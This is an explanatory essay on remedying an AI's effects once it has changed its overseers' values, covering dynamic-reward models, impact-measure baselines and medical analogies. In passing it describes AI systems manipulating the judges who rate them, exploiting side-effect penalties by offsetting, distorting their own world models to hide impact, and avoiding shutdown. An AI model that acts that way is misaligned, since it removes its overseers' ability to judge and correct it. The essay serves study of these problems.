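# Correcting an AI's effects after it has changed the values of its overseers

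## What goes wrong when an AI changes the people who judge it

People who deploy an AI system usually keep some power to stop it, overrule it or repair the damage it causes. An *overseer* is a person or body whose judgment is used to approve, stop or correct an AI system, such as a user who rates a chatbot's answers, a company that tests a model before releasing it, or a regulator that can order a product off the market. *Remediation* is action to undo or repair what the system did. It needs a *judge*, someone who decides which of the system's effects count as harm and, later, whether the repair has worked.

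Correcting an AI's effects assumes that the judge's standards come from somewhere other than the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing methods of AI alignment (making AI systems act as people want) treat human preferences as fixed, although preferences change over time and AI systems can help to change them. Once a system has changed what its judge cares about, the judge is assessing its effects by a standard that the system helped to shape. It is then unclear what a correction should restore and who is fit to decide.

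### Noticing, judging, reversing

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of a chemical plant, and the system saves money by discharging waste into a river. Ordinary correction takes three steps. People notice an effect (the fish are dying), judge it harmful, and reverse it by stopping the discharge and cleaning the water.

Any of these can fail. The plant's reports may be false, so nobody notices the pollution. Or nobody may be able to clean the river. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back what an AI agent did may be impossible once the agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions. That is a serious failure, but people who cannot clean their river still know that they have lost something, and they can demand compensation and forbid the next plant.

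Now suppose that the system also runs the town's news feed and its residents' personal assistants, and that over some years the residents stop caring about the river. They see the dead fish and can describe the pollution accurately, but they don't see it as a loss. Nobody tries to reverse it, however cheap that would be, and the residents think spending public money on clean water would harm the town. They have become a *corrupted judge*, a judge whose standard of evaluation the system has changed in a way that makes it unreliable for judging that system's effects. A changed standard isn't necessarily unreliable, since people also change their minds about rivers for good reasons.

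The failure can reinforce itself, because developers train many AI systems partly on human approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that training on the approval of raters whose judgment has degraded would produce systems that increasingly reward the conditions that make their oversight ineffective. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of the AI assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, which hints at this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes auditing approval against independent measures of oversight quality. An auditor could test tired or deskilled raters by planting known errors and counting how many they catch, but it is much harder to say what would count as an error when raters have come to want different things.

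### Preferences, beliefs and institutions

Residents may approve the pollution because what they want has changed, because they believe something false, or because the body that decides for them has changed. Sharma and colleagues separate beliefs from values with a similar case, in which someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest, which holds endangered species, is degraded scrubland. Or the person might know what the forest is but come under pressure, without realising it, to rank economic needs above protecting it. A survey of the forest's species could refute the false belief, but not the ranking.

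David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* gives the classic account of why evidence can correct a desire only if the desire rests on a false belief. For Hume, a desire is a kind of passion, and a passion is "an original existence". It doesn't represent anything, so it cannot be false, and it is unreasonable only when a false judgment accompanies it. A person who craves a fruit because they think it delicious stops craving it on learning that it isn't. But a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch a finger has, on this view, made no mistake that reason could point out. Likewise, learning the facts could change the minds of residents who accept the waste because they think it harmless, but not of residents who already know what it does and don't mind. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction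 in psychological terms, between cognitive states, which concern what the world is like, and conative states, which concern what it ought to be like.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that people often keep a belief despite the evidence or drop a desire when the facts go against it, so the contrast between the two is less clean as psychology. They discuss an anecdote by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list and the purchases differ, the shopper has made a mistake, but if the detective's notes and the purchases differ, the notes are wrong. Desires are supposed to work like the list and beliefs like the notes. Sobel and Copp's counterexamples are Fred, who sees enormous black clouds coming and stays sure that it will not rain, and Sue, who roots for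 a football team only until it starts losing.

However, correcting a belief requires something to check it against, not a definition of belief. The weather will determine whether Fred's forecast is right, even if he never checks. Sobel and Copp themselves accept that beliefs and desires have different norms of rationality.

The asymmetry also appears when researchers try to express limits on influence mathematically. For beliefs, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines an error relative to the evidence, E(b), and requires that the system not increase the expected error from one step to the next. This covers only factual error, not moral disagreement. The paper's limits on preference change contain no such error term. They measure how far a person's preferences have moved from where a reference policy would have taken them, and how dissatisfied the person is, looking back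 at the end, with how things went. But the distance doesn't show whether a change was an improvement or damage, and the system has already changed the person who is looking back. Kanwal and Tran concede that alignment stays underdetermined until someone commits to a view about which changes are improvements.

Some of what looks like preference can be checked. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions, the formulas that encode what people want from an AI system, often mix things wanted for their own sake with things wanted as a means to something else. A resident who says they don't care about the river may really think that the plant's jobs will keep the town alive, which is a forecast that can be checked. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that people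 construct their preferences from reasons and values, so one can at least ask for the reasons. People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences, and can disown a desire they find in themselves. These checks are useful, but they test whether a preference is consistent with a person's other commitments, and a system that shifted the preference may have shifted those as well.

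A false belief can also be hard to catch, because the residents need measurements that the system did not supply, and they need to trust those measurements.

Institutions are harder to classify, because their standards can change without anyone's values changing. A river authority could stop counting dead fish as damage because software now drafts its thresholds, even though every resident and official still cares about fish as before. Sharma and colleagues summarise an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that as AI displaces people from roles in the economy and in culture, people lose the ability to keep those systems in line with human values. Some of these changes are recorded, so anyone can compare the authority's old thresholds with the new ones. But whether the new ones are worse is again a question about values, and the authority is the body that would ordinarily answer it.

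### A model in which the standard can change

To make the problem precise, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, a system in some state takes an action, moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both, and collects a reward. One fixed reward function scores every move. The task is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) lets the scoring change along the way. It consists of ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where

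- S is the set of states of the outside world;
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in, where a cognitive state includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- A is the set of actions open to the AI;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a;
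- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ, which gives the score that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to that move.

The AI's action can therefore change the person as well as the river. Any θ can score any move, including moves that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state, so the model can represent someone who is appalled now at the thought of later being happily manipulated.

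Here, a policy *influences* the person if their cognitive states develop differently under it than they would under a policy of always doing nothing. This definition is neutral, so it also covers the influence of a good teacher.

Carroll and colleagues argue that it doesn't help to take the simpler approach of including θ in the state of the world and keeping a single reward function that depends on it. Doing so either implicitly judges each moment by the standard the person holds at that moment, or leaves open which standard counts, as the DR-MDP already did.

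### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has one state of the world, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The AI can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The scores for each step are these:

| Standard | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
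|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once converted | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants the AI always to show him them, even if he stops being one. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone scores 30 by the natural standard and −300 by the converted one. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −300 by the natural standard and 300 by the converted one. The case is *normatively ambiguous*, meaning no policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have. More information about Bob would not help, because the AI may already know both reward functions exactly.

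The ambiguity becomes a problem when a designer has to pick a rule. Suppose each step is scored by the standard Bob holds at the time, much as a recommender system counts clicks. The first exposure scores -100, because Bob is still his natural self, and every later one scores 100, because by then he approves. After two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. After three it is 100 compared with 30, and the gap keeps widening. A system that maximises this sum over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob.

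One could accept that converting Bob is best if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes natural Bob's points and converted Bob's points can be compared and added together, and both assumptions are contested. Perhaps natural Bob's −100 is too small, and he should object more strongly the longer his conversion would last. But converted Bob can raise his figures in response, and the two can keep raising them without end.

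Most readers will probably side with natural Bob anyway. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge, while energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. Here the influence can look good and the changed person can look like the better judge, though not to everyone, since nudging people who don't want it may be paternalistic. The two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and payoffs, so a general rule that takes only these as inputs must treat them alike. If natural Bob and energised Diana are the right judges, any such rule gets one of the two cases wrong.

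Carroll and colleagues conclude only that the formal structure alone may not identify the right behaviour, and so may not show which judge is corrupted. One could object that the model omits whatever distinguishes Bob from Diana and should include it. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could elicit all the morally relevant detail from people and express it as rewards.

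One such detail is that conspiracy theories are mostly false, which arguably accounts for much of the intuition against converted Bob. If so, his case is partly one of changed beliefs, and a fact-checker could do some of the judging. If the AI had instead given Bob only a passion for military parades, which he used to find repellent, it would be much less obvious which Bob should decide.

### What to restore, and who decides

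In the river example, a successful correction could mean clean water, residents who care about clean water again, or both. Cleaning only the water leaves residents who would let it be polluted again, while reviving only their concern leaves them grieving over a dead river and, by their own standards, worse off than before anyone helped them. What to restore is a separate question from who decides, which could be the residents as they are, the residents as they were, a court or some outsider. Even with a full description of the town before the AI arrived, someone has to judge which changes since then are damage, because some, such as the town's doctors curing an illness, should not be reversed.

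Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI that can change the person it serves, and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Proposals for correcting an AI's influence afterward overlap considerably with these objectives. One is to restore the world to a baseline, such as how it would be now if the AI had never acted. Another is to decide by the values people held before the system could alter them. A third is to let the people affected decide by their present values, since they will live with the result. A fourth is to reverse only the changes that came about illegitimately, for example through deception. A fifth is to find a judge whom the AI has not influenced. Some would instead focus on preventing the influence, on the grounds that by the time a correction is due, there may be nobody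 left who is fit to order it.

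## Restoring the world to a baseline

One way to avoid relying on a corrupted judge is to replace judgment with measurement. Someone picks a reference state, the *baseline*, measures how far the actual world has moved from it, and closes the gap. Courts often set damages this way, by asking what payment would put an injured person where they would have been without the injury. In the river town, nobody would need to ask the residents whether they mind the dead fish. The correction would restore whatever fish the river would have had without the AI, and presumably also whatever concern the residents would have had for them.

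Most of the technical work on baselines is about preventing side effects rather than repairing them. But both tasks require deciding what to compare the world with, and researchers have found that every obvious choice fails in some cases.

### Penalising an AI for side effects

An *impact measure* is a formula that penalises an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. Designers want one because they cannot list everything that an AI should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, imagine an agent that has to cross a room as quickly as possible, with a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on speed, it will walk through the vase. A flat ban on irreversible changes would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from ever making an omelette, because nobody can unbreak eggs. Krakovna and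 colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. At each step the AI receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that results, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state at that moment, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that deviation counts. With a suitable β, saving a second isn't worth a vase, but an omelette is worth the eggs.

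Finding a suitable β can be hard. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that designers often start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the AI does what they want. A single reduction may then turn an AI that does nothing into one that is unsafe.

The deviation d also needs a definition, and an obvious candidate is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x, meaning the largest expected value of γ^N that the AI can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ = 1, reachability is the AI's best chance of ever getting from x to y. We could then set d to 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). But once the AI has broken one vase, it cannot return to the baseline, so the penalty is at its maximum and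 breaking ninety-nine more vases does not increase it.

*Relative reachability* solves this by looking at every state that the AI could have reached from the baseline:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

For each state s, the formula calculates how much less reachable s is from the current state than from the baseline. It ignores gains in reachability and averages the losses over all |S| states. Suppose a room contains only two vases, each intact or broken, so that there are four possible states, and let γ = 1. From a baseline with both vases intact, the AI can reach all four states, since it can break either vase, both or neither. After it breaks one, it can reach only two states, and the deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 3/4 = 0.75. The simpler measure would give 1 in both cases.

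Relative reachability is an odd measure of influence on people because it depends on what the AI itself can still bring about. Suppose an AI talks someone into a view and could talk them out of it again. With γ = 1, the measure assigns no penalty to the conversion, because the AI can still reach every state it could reach before. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this literature, raise the general problem that a powerful enough agent can change the world a great deal without losing any of its options. A more persuasive system could therefore have a smaller measured impact. For attitudes, a plain distance on a scale seems safer.

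Researchers are still developing such measures. *Attainable utility preservation*, which is related to relative reachability, compares how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals from each state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on it by replacing the fixed penalty weight with one that is recalibrated as the system runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The baseline is a separate choice from the measure of distance.

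### Three baselines and how they fail

| Baseline | In symbols | State used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | s′_t = s_0 | The world as it was when the AI was switched on |
| Inaction | s′_t = s_t^(0) | The world as it would now be if the AI had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | s′_t = s_t^(t−1) | The world as it would now be if the AI had skipped only its latest action |

The number in brackets marks the step from which the AI does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in small grid worlds, where a learning agent moves from square to square. They scaled the results so that 1 means the behaviour they wanted and 0 means the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

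In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square and can do so just as fast without touching the sushi. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, it took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Eating sushi is irreversible, so the agent would have lost points when the customer ate it, even though the agent didn't cause that. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*. The inaction baseline removes the problem, since the customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

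The inaction baseline has its own failure, called *offsetting*. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent lifted the vase off the belt, collected its points, and put it back to break. This happened with discounted relative reachability but not with γ = 1, because the undiscounted version doesn't penalise reversible changes such as lifting a vase.

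With the stepwise baseline, the agent did well in both worlds. It is penalized for each action once, at the time, and gains nothing by undoing it later. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would have broken anyway, so the AI is not penalized. Designers can handle this by simulating the future with and without the latest action, and penalizing the AI for the difference when it lets go of the vase. Even so, once the AI has been penalized, it has no reason to catch the vase.

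*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives two everyday examples. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it, because by the next step an open door is the default. In the other example, an AI has accelerated a car toward its destination, and if it now does nothing, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The AI was penalized for that predicted collision when it accelerated, and braking doesn't cancel the penalty. It would probably be penalized again for braking, since that departs from what would otherwise happen.

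Vika described the stepwise baseline as the one researchers considered best at the time, because it removes both interference and offsetting. But it looks like the worst of the three for remediation, because remediating means offsetting. Undoing an AI's harms requires a baseline that still counts them years later, and the stepwise baseline stops counting them after a single step.

That leaves the problem of undoing harms without undoing benefits. Suppose the AI that ran the chemical plant also found a leak in the town's gas main. Without the AI, a street would have blown up, and nobody thinks a proper correction would include causing that explosion. Vika proposes keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the AI for every moment in which the task stays done, so that it would lose more reward than it gained by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough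 to prevent this may also be large enough to make the AI ignore other harms. They add that many tasks have no clear end point, and that an AI that keeps collecting reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest working out which later states are consequences of achieving the goal and protecting only those. This requires a causal model of the situation and a more clearly defined goal than "run the plant well".

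Offsetting also becomes riskier with time. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing changes made long ago may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that rely on them. After ten years, the town's fishermen may have retrained as plant workers and bought houses on the wages. Shutting the plant to restore the river would then take away their new jobs, and the restored fishing jobs may go to other people.

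### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines also assume that an AI does no harm by doing nothing. This is plausible for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting, so the stepwise baseline includes a crash. If the AI took over from a human driver in a moving car, the ordinary inaction baseline includes a crash too.

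An AI can also avoid a penalty for smaller harms when the baseline is a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where the default at any moment is to leave the road and crash. An AI that spills coffee over the seats would not be penalized, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a more complex test environment for side effects in *SafeLife 1.0*. They conclude that every baseline has some disadvantage and that finding the best one is an unsolved problem.

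Designers can use a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, as the baseline instead of inaction. Lindner and colleagues agree but note that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Choosing a baseline is harder still when the AI acts on people. Consider someone who has talked to a therapy chatbot every night for a year. If the chatbot had skipped only its latest action, it would have stopped replying mid-conversation, perhaps while the person was in crisis. If it had never existed, the person might have found a human therapist, a worse chatbot, or nobody. Whoever picks one of these as the baseline is judging what the person was owed.

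### An attitude on a scale from 0 to 10

A hypothetical example helps show how the baselines differ. Suppose a resident's support for the chemical plant is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and starts at 4. Without the AI, it would have risen steadily to 5 over ten steps, or 0.1 a step, because of influences such as conversations with neighbours. With the AI, it has risen steadily to 8 over the same ten steps, or 0.4 a step. Deviation is the distance between two values on the scale.

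| Baseline | Comparison value after ten steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | 4 | 4 |
| Inaction | 5 | 3 |
| Stepwise inaction | 7.7 | 0.3 |

A correction based on the starting state would return the resident to 4, erasing the one point by which they would have changed their mind without the AI. As in the sushi problem, this baseline also gives the AI a reason to interfere while it is running, in this case by holding people at 4 and stopping their neighbours from persuading them.

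The inaction baseline includes the natural drift, so the target is 5 and the AI's effect is 3 points, which is what most people would mean by the AI's effect. If the drift continues, the target will be 6 after twenty steps, and a late correction that still aims for 5 would overshoot. Offsetting can also happen with attitudes. If someone had asked the AI to help them get rid of a fear of flying, an AI penalised for departing from the baseline could have a reason to bring the fear back once the course was over.

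Under the stepwise baseline, the AI receives a penalty of 0.3 at each step, or 3 in total, and the baseline then starts from 8. If the AI does nothing for the next ten steps, it receives no further penalty, and the resident drifts to 9, whereas they would have been at 6 without the AI. If it instead spends those ten steps pulling the resident back by 0.3 a step relative to the drift, they arrive at 6, but the AI receives another penalty of 3, the same as for the original influence.

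### How values would have developed anyway

Of the three, then, the inaction baseline comes closest to isolating what the AI did. Carroll and colleagues give a version of it for values in the DR-MDP, their model in which the AI can change the person's reward function. They define a person's *natural reward evolution* as the probability distribution

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

over the sequences of cognitive states that the person could go through in H steps, given π_noop, the policy of always doing nothing. They then consider an objective that uses this distribution as its standard. The *natural-shifts objective* tells the AI to choose the policy that maximises

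E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

This objective scores the AI at each step by the standards the person might have held by then without the AI, weighting each by its probability. The motivation is that people's values change even without AI, so holding them to the values they started with, as the initial-reward objective does, would leave no room for growth.

This works for Bob, who would go on disliking conspiracy theories if left alone. But it leaves Diana on the couch, because she would have stayed tired without the AI. Carroll and colleagues count this as a flaw, because the objective rules out helping anyone become better than they would have been anyway.

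They also point out that the natural course isn't guaranteed to be good. An AI that followed this objective would steadily supply conspiracy theories to someone who would have become a conspiracy theorist without its help. The natural course is only what would happen if one particular system did nothing, so it still includes the influence of advertisers, demagogues and other companies' AI systems. If ten systems each push the town in the same direction, the natural course for each one includes the pressure from the other nine.

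A less obvious flaw is that the objective judges outcomes by the values the person would have had without the AI, but doesn't keep their actual values close to those. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition but never act on it, so the AI scores well by pushing him into a poet's life. He then hates that life, which scores −10 at every step by his new values. His dislike has no effect on the objective, because he wouldn't have felt it without the AI.

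### Estimating a world without the AI

All of this assumes that someone knows how people would have developed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate this for systems that choose what users see online. Ideally, they would have measured how a user's preferences evolve when the user can take in all the available content, with no system selecting it. No user can do that, so they used a recommender that picks items at random to approximate having none. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how preferences would shift under recommenders that had not been deployed.

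The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users developed under it. The same content scored −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would have had under a random recommender. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from users' initial and natural preferences, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57 respectively. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat, but users would have liked the result under either set of preferences.

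Those figures use the true rules by which the simulated preferences changed. Nobody knows the equivalent rules for real people. When the researchers used their learned model instead, it gave 2.05 for the figure that was actually −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the other overall, which may be enough for a company choosing between two systems before launch. But someone repairing the damage afterward has to know how far to move people and in which direction, and the model's estimate had the wrong sign even in a simulation far simpler than a town.

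The most reliable way to learn what would have happened without an AI system is to withhold it from some people and compare them with those who use it. Once everyone has used the system for years, no such comparison group remains. People who depend on it may refuse to give it up for a study, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Even someone who never used it has talked to neighbours who did and read newspapers it helped to write. Surveys from before the launch would show what people valued then and perhaps how their values were changing, but projecting that trend forward becomes less reliable with each year. Carroll and colleagues (2024) concede that it is difficult to say what doing nothing means in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where this is especially difficult.

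The world without the AI could also have turned out in more than one way. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and random elements in some levels can lead from the same starting state to very different patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare the agent's effects with a sample of 1,000 states rather than one. Even two runs in which the agent does nothing differ by roughly a tenth of the average number of randomly changing cells. People are likely to vary too. Perhaps 5 was the average of where residents would have ended up, with some at 2 and some at 8. If the average is now 8, researchers could conclude that the AI moved the town, but not that it moved a particular resident who is at 8, so they wouldn't know whom to move back.

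It also matters who estimates the baseline. In an impact measure, the AI usually computes the baseline with its own model of the world, and Naiff and Goel worry that it would have an incentive to alter that model until its impact looked low. A company has a similar incentive to choose whichever comparison makes its product look best. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the side effects of AI agents' actions, addresses part of this problem by writing the do-nothing alternative into a contract in advance, so that the operator cannot choose it after seeing the price. The contract settles which action to compare with, but not what would have followed from it, which is most of the dispute after a decade of influence on a whole town.

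### Why a distance is not a verdict

Even if someone solves all these problems and proves beyond doubt that the AI moved the resident by 3 points, whether to move them back depends on what the scale measures. Many people would welcome a 3-point rise in willingness to vaccinate one's children, but not a 3-point rise in contempt for the next town along the river. When a reader suggested that an impact measure should assign a value to its baseline, Vika replied that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. It is used to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause.

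Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to show what goes wrong when a designer relies only on distance from a baseline. The AI that runs the plant loses points according to how much the mass of waste it releases differs from that of an idle plant. It therefore picks the reaction that produces the least waste for the output, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release more of something harmless, such as oxygen. Changing the weight on the penalty doesn't help, because the AI either shuts the plant down or risks poisoning the river. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so had no downside, because that is also a deviation from the baseline.

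Measuring an AI's impact also depends on values, because someone has to decide which differences matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that an AI's actions might slightly shift the Earth's balance and so displace the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, but in the river town that feedback would come from residents who no longer care about fish.

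A baseline can support a verdict if someone supplies the values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw the line between beneficial and detrimental at V_0, the expected value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. To grade how bad an outcome is, they add V_⊥, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. An agent's performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

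V ≤ V_0 − η(V_0 − V_⊥)

In Marklund and colleagues' grid-world example, V_0 is about 7.8 and V_⊥ is 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has destroyed half of what people had built up or could have expected. This measure is much closer to what a judge needs than a distance alone. But every term in it comes from the designer's reward function, which they treat as fixed and assume the designer could write down, given enough time. If the AI has moved the designer from 5 to 8, there are two reward functions to choose from, and they may put the same outcome on opposite sides of the line.

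## Letting people's earlier values decide

When an AI has changed what people value, the advantage of judging its effects by their earlier values is that the AI did not shape them. The river town could judge the death of its fish by what residents cared about in the year before the chemical plant opened, the last year in which the AI had not influenced their values.

Asking the residents of that year differs from using the starting-state baseline because the residents can tell an improvement from damage, while distance from the starting state doesn't distinguish the two. For example, the town's doctors have since cured an illness. The residents of that year would have welcomed the cure, but restoring the world of that year would bring the illness back.

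People already make choices meant to bind their later selves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. An *advance directive* is a more serious version, in which a patient writes down what doctors should do if the patient can no longer decide. If people can do that, a town could presumably decide in advance which of an AI's effects it would want reversed, even if its residents later stopped minding them.

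### Margo's directive

The best-known defence of such documents is in *Life's Dominion* (1993), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had called one of the happiest people he knew. She painted, enjoyed music and read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped from day to day. Dworkin supposes that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. The question is whether doctors should now let her die of an illness they could cure, even though she is content.

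Dworkin thinks Margo's directive should be followed. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, in living the kind of life one believes is good. He argues that Margo still has critical interests, although she has forgotten them, because they concern her life as a whole. He also holds that we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own convictions, and Margo has lost the capacity to do this. Her present contentment is therefore not a new decision that could replace the old one.

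In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that people who sign directives usually know little about what dementia is like for the person who has it, and by the time they find out, they can no longer revise the directive. She adds that many people don't live by a plan for their whole life and would rather take things as they come. She also asks why the earlier Margo should have authority over someone who may share few of her memories and intentions. The woman with dementia enjoys her days, and Dresser thinks the law may put her interests first.

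Dworkin's argument gives less support to the town's earlier residents than it seems to. It depends on Margo's incapacity, and he accepts that a competent person who changes their mind overrides their own earlier instructions. The residents who no longer care about the river can still hold jobs, follow arguments and make plans. To use Dworkin against them, someone would have to show that the AI damaged their capacity to decide, not merely that it changed what they decide. Dresser's point about ignorance also applies, because the earlier residents had never lived beside the plant, while the present ones remember the town with and without it, if their memories are reliable.

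But another dementia case shows a problem with leaving everything to the later person. *Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice, describes a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease who had asked for assisted suicide repeatedly over a year. An independent consultant did not accept that his suffering was unbearable. The review adds that as the illness progressed, he would become less aware of his deficits and so suffer less. By that reasoning, the more thoroughly the AI changed the minds of the river town's residents, the less harmful the pollution would be.

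### Asking with the stimulator off

Once someone's values have changed, it is usually too late to consult the person they were before. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) reports an exception from the Netherlands. A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease had received deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes pass a current through part of the brain. Three years later he was manic, chaotic and megalomaniac, and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his motor symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No intermediate setting controlled both his mania and his motor symptoms.

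The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, mentally well but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move. The doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and the ward, so they had him legally committed.

The man authorised his own return to the altered state while his mind was clear. If the doctors had assumed that they should restore his unstimulated condition, they would have kept him in bed against his will. Someone judging by their earlier values may want to keep a change, so letting those values decide does not require restoring them.

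It is less clear why the choice he made with the stimulator off had the authority. Switching it off didn't really bring back his earlier self, since he had lived through three more years of a progressive disease, and his severe disability put outside pressure on the choice. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that switching off the current removes most of its influence but doesn't restore the brain tissue to its original condition. They also describe a fictional patient, Margaret, whose stimulator prevents epileptic seizures. She can weigh a complex decision only with the device on, so she is a better judge under its influence.

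The Dutch doctors based their decision on competence. That test can't settle cases where the patient is competent in both states, like that of Ruth, another of Meier and D'Sa's fictional patients. Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she rejects a demanding operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face the operation. She understands the options equally well each time. Meier and D'Sa recommend asking such patients once in each state, and treating an answer as uninfluenced by the device if it is the same both times. If the answers differ, the comparison shows that the device affects the patient's answer, but not which answer to follow.

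Some philosophers look to authenticity instead. According to *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), Felicitas Kraemer, who wrote about the Dutch patient, holds that respecting a person's competence can conflict with respecting their authenticity. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that her conclusions rest on one patient's testimony, and notes that the philosopher Walter Glannon discusses the case in terms of autonomy.

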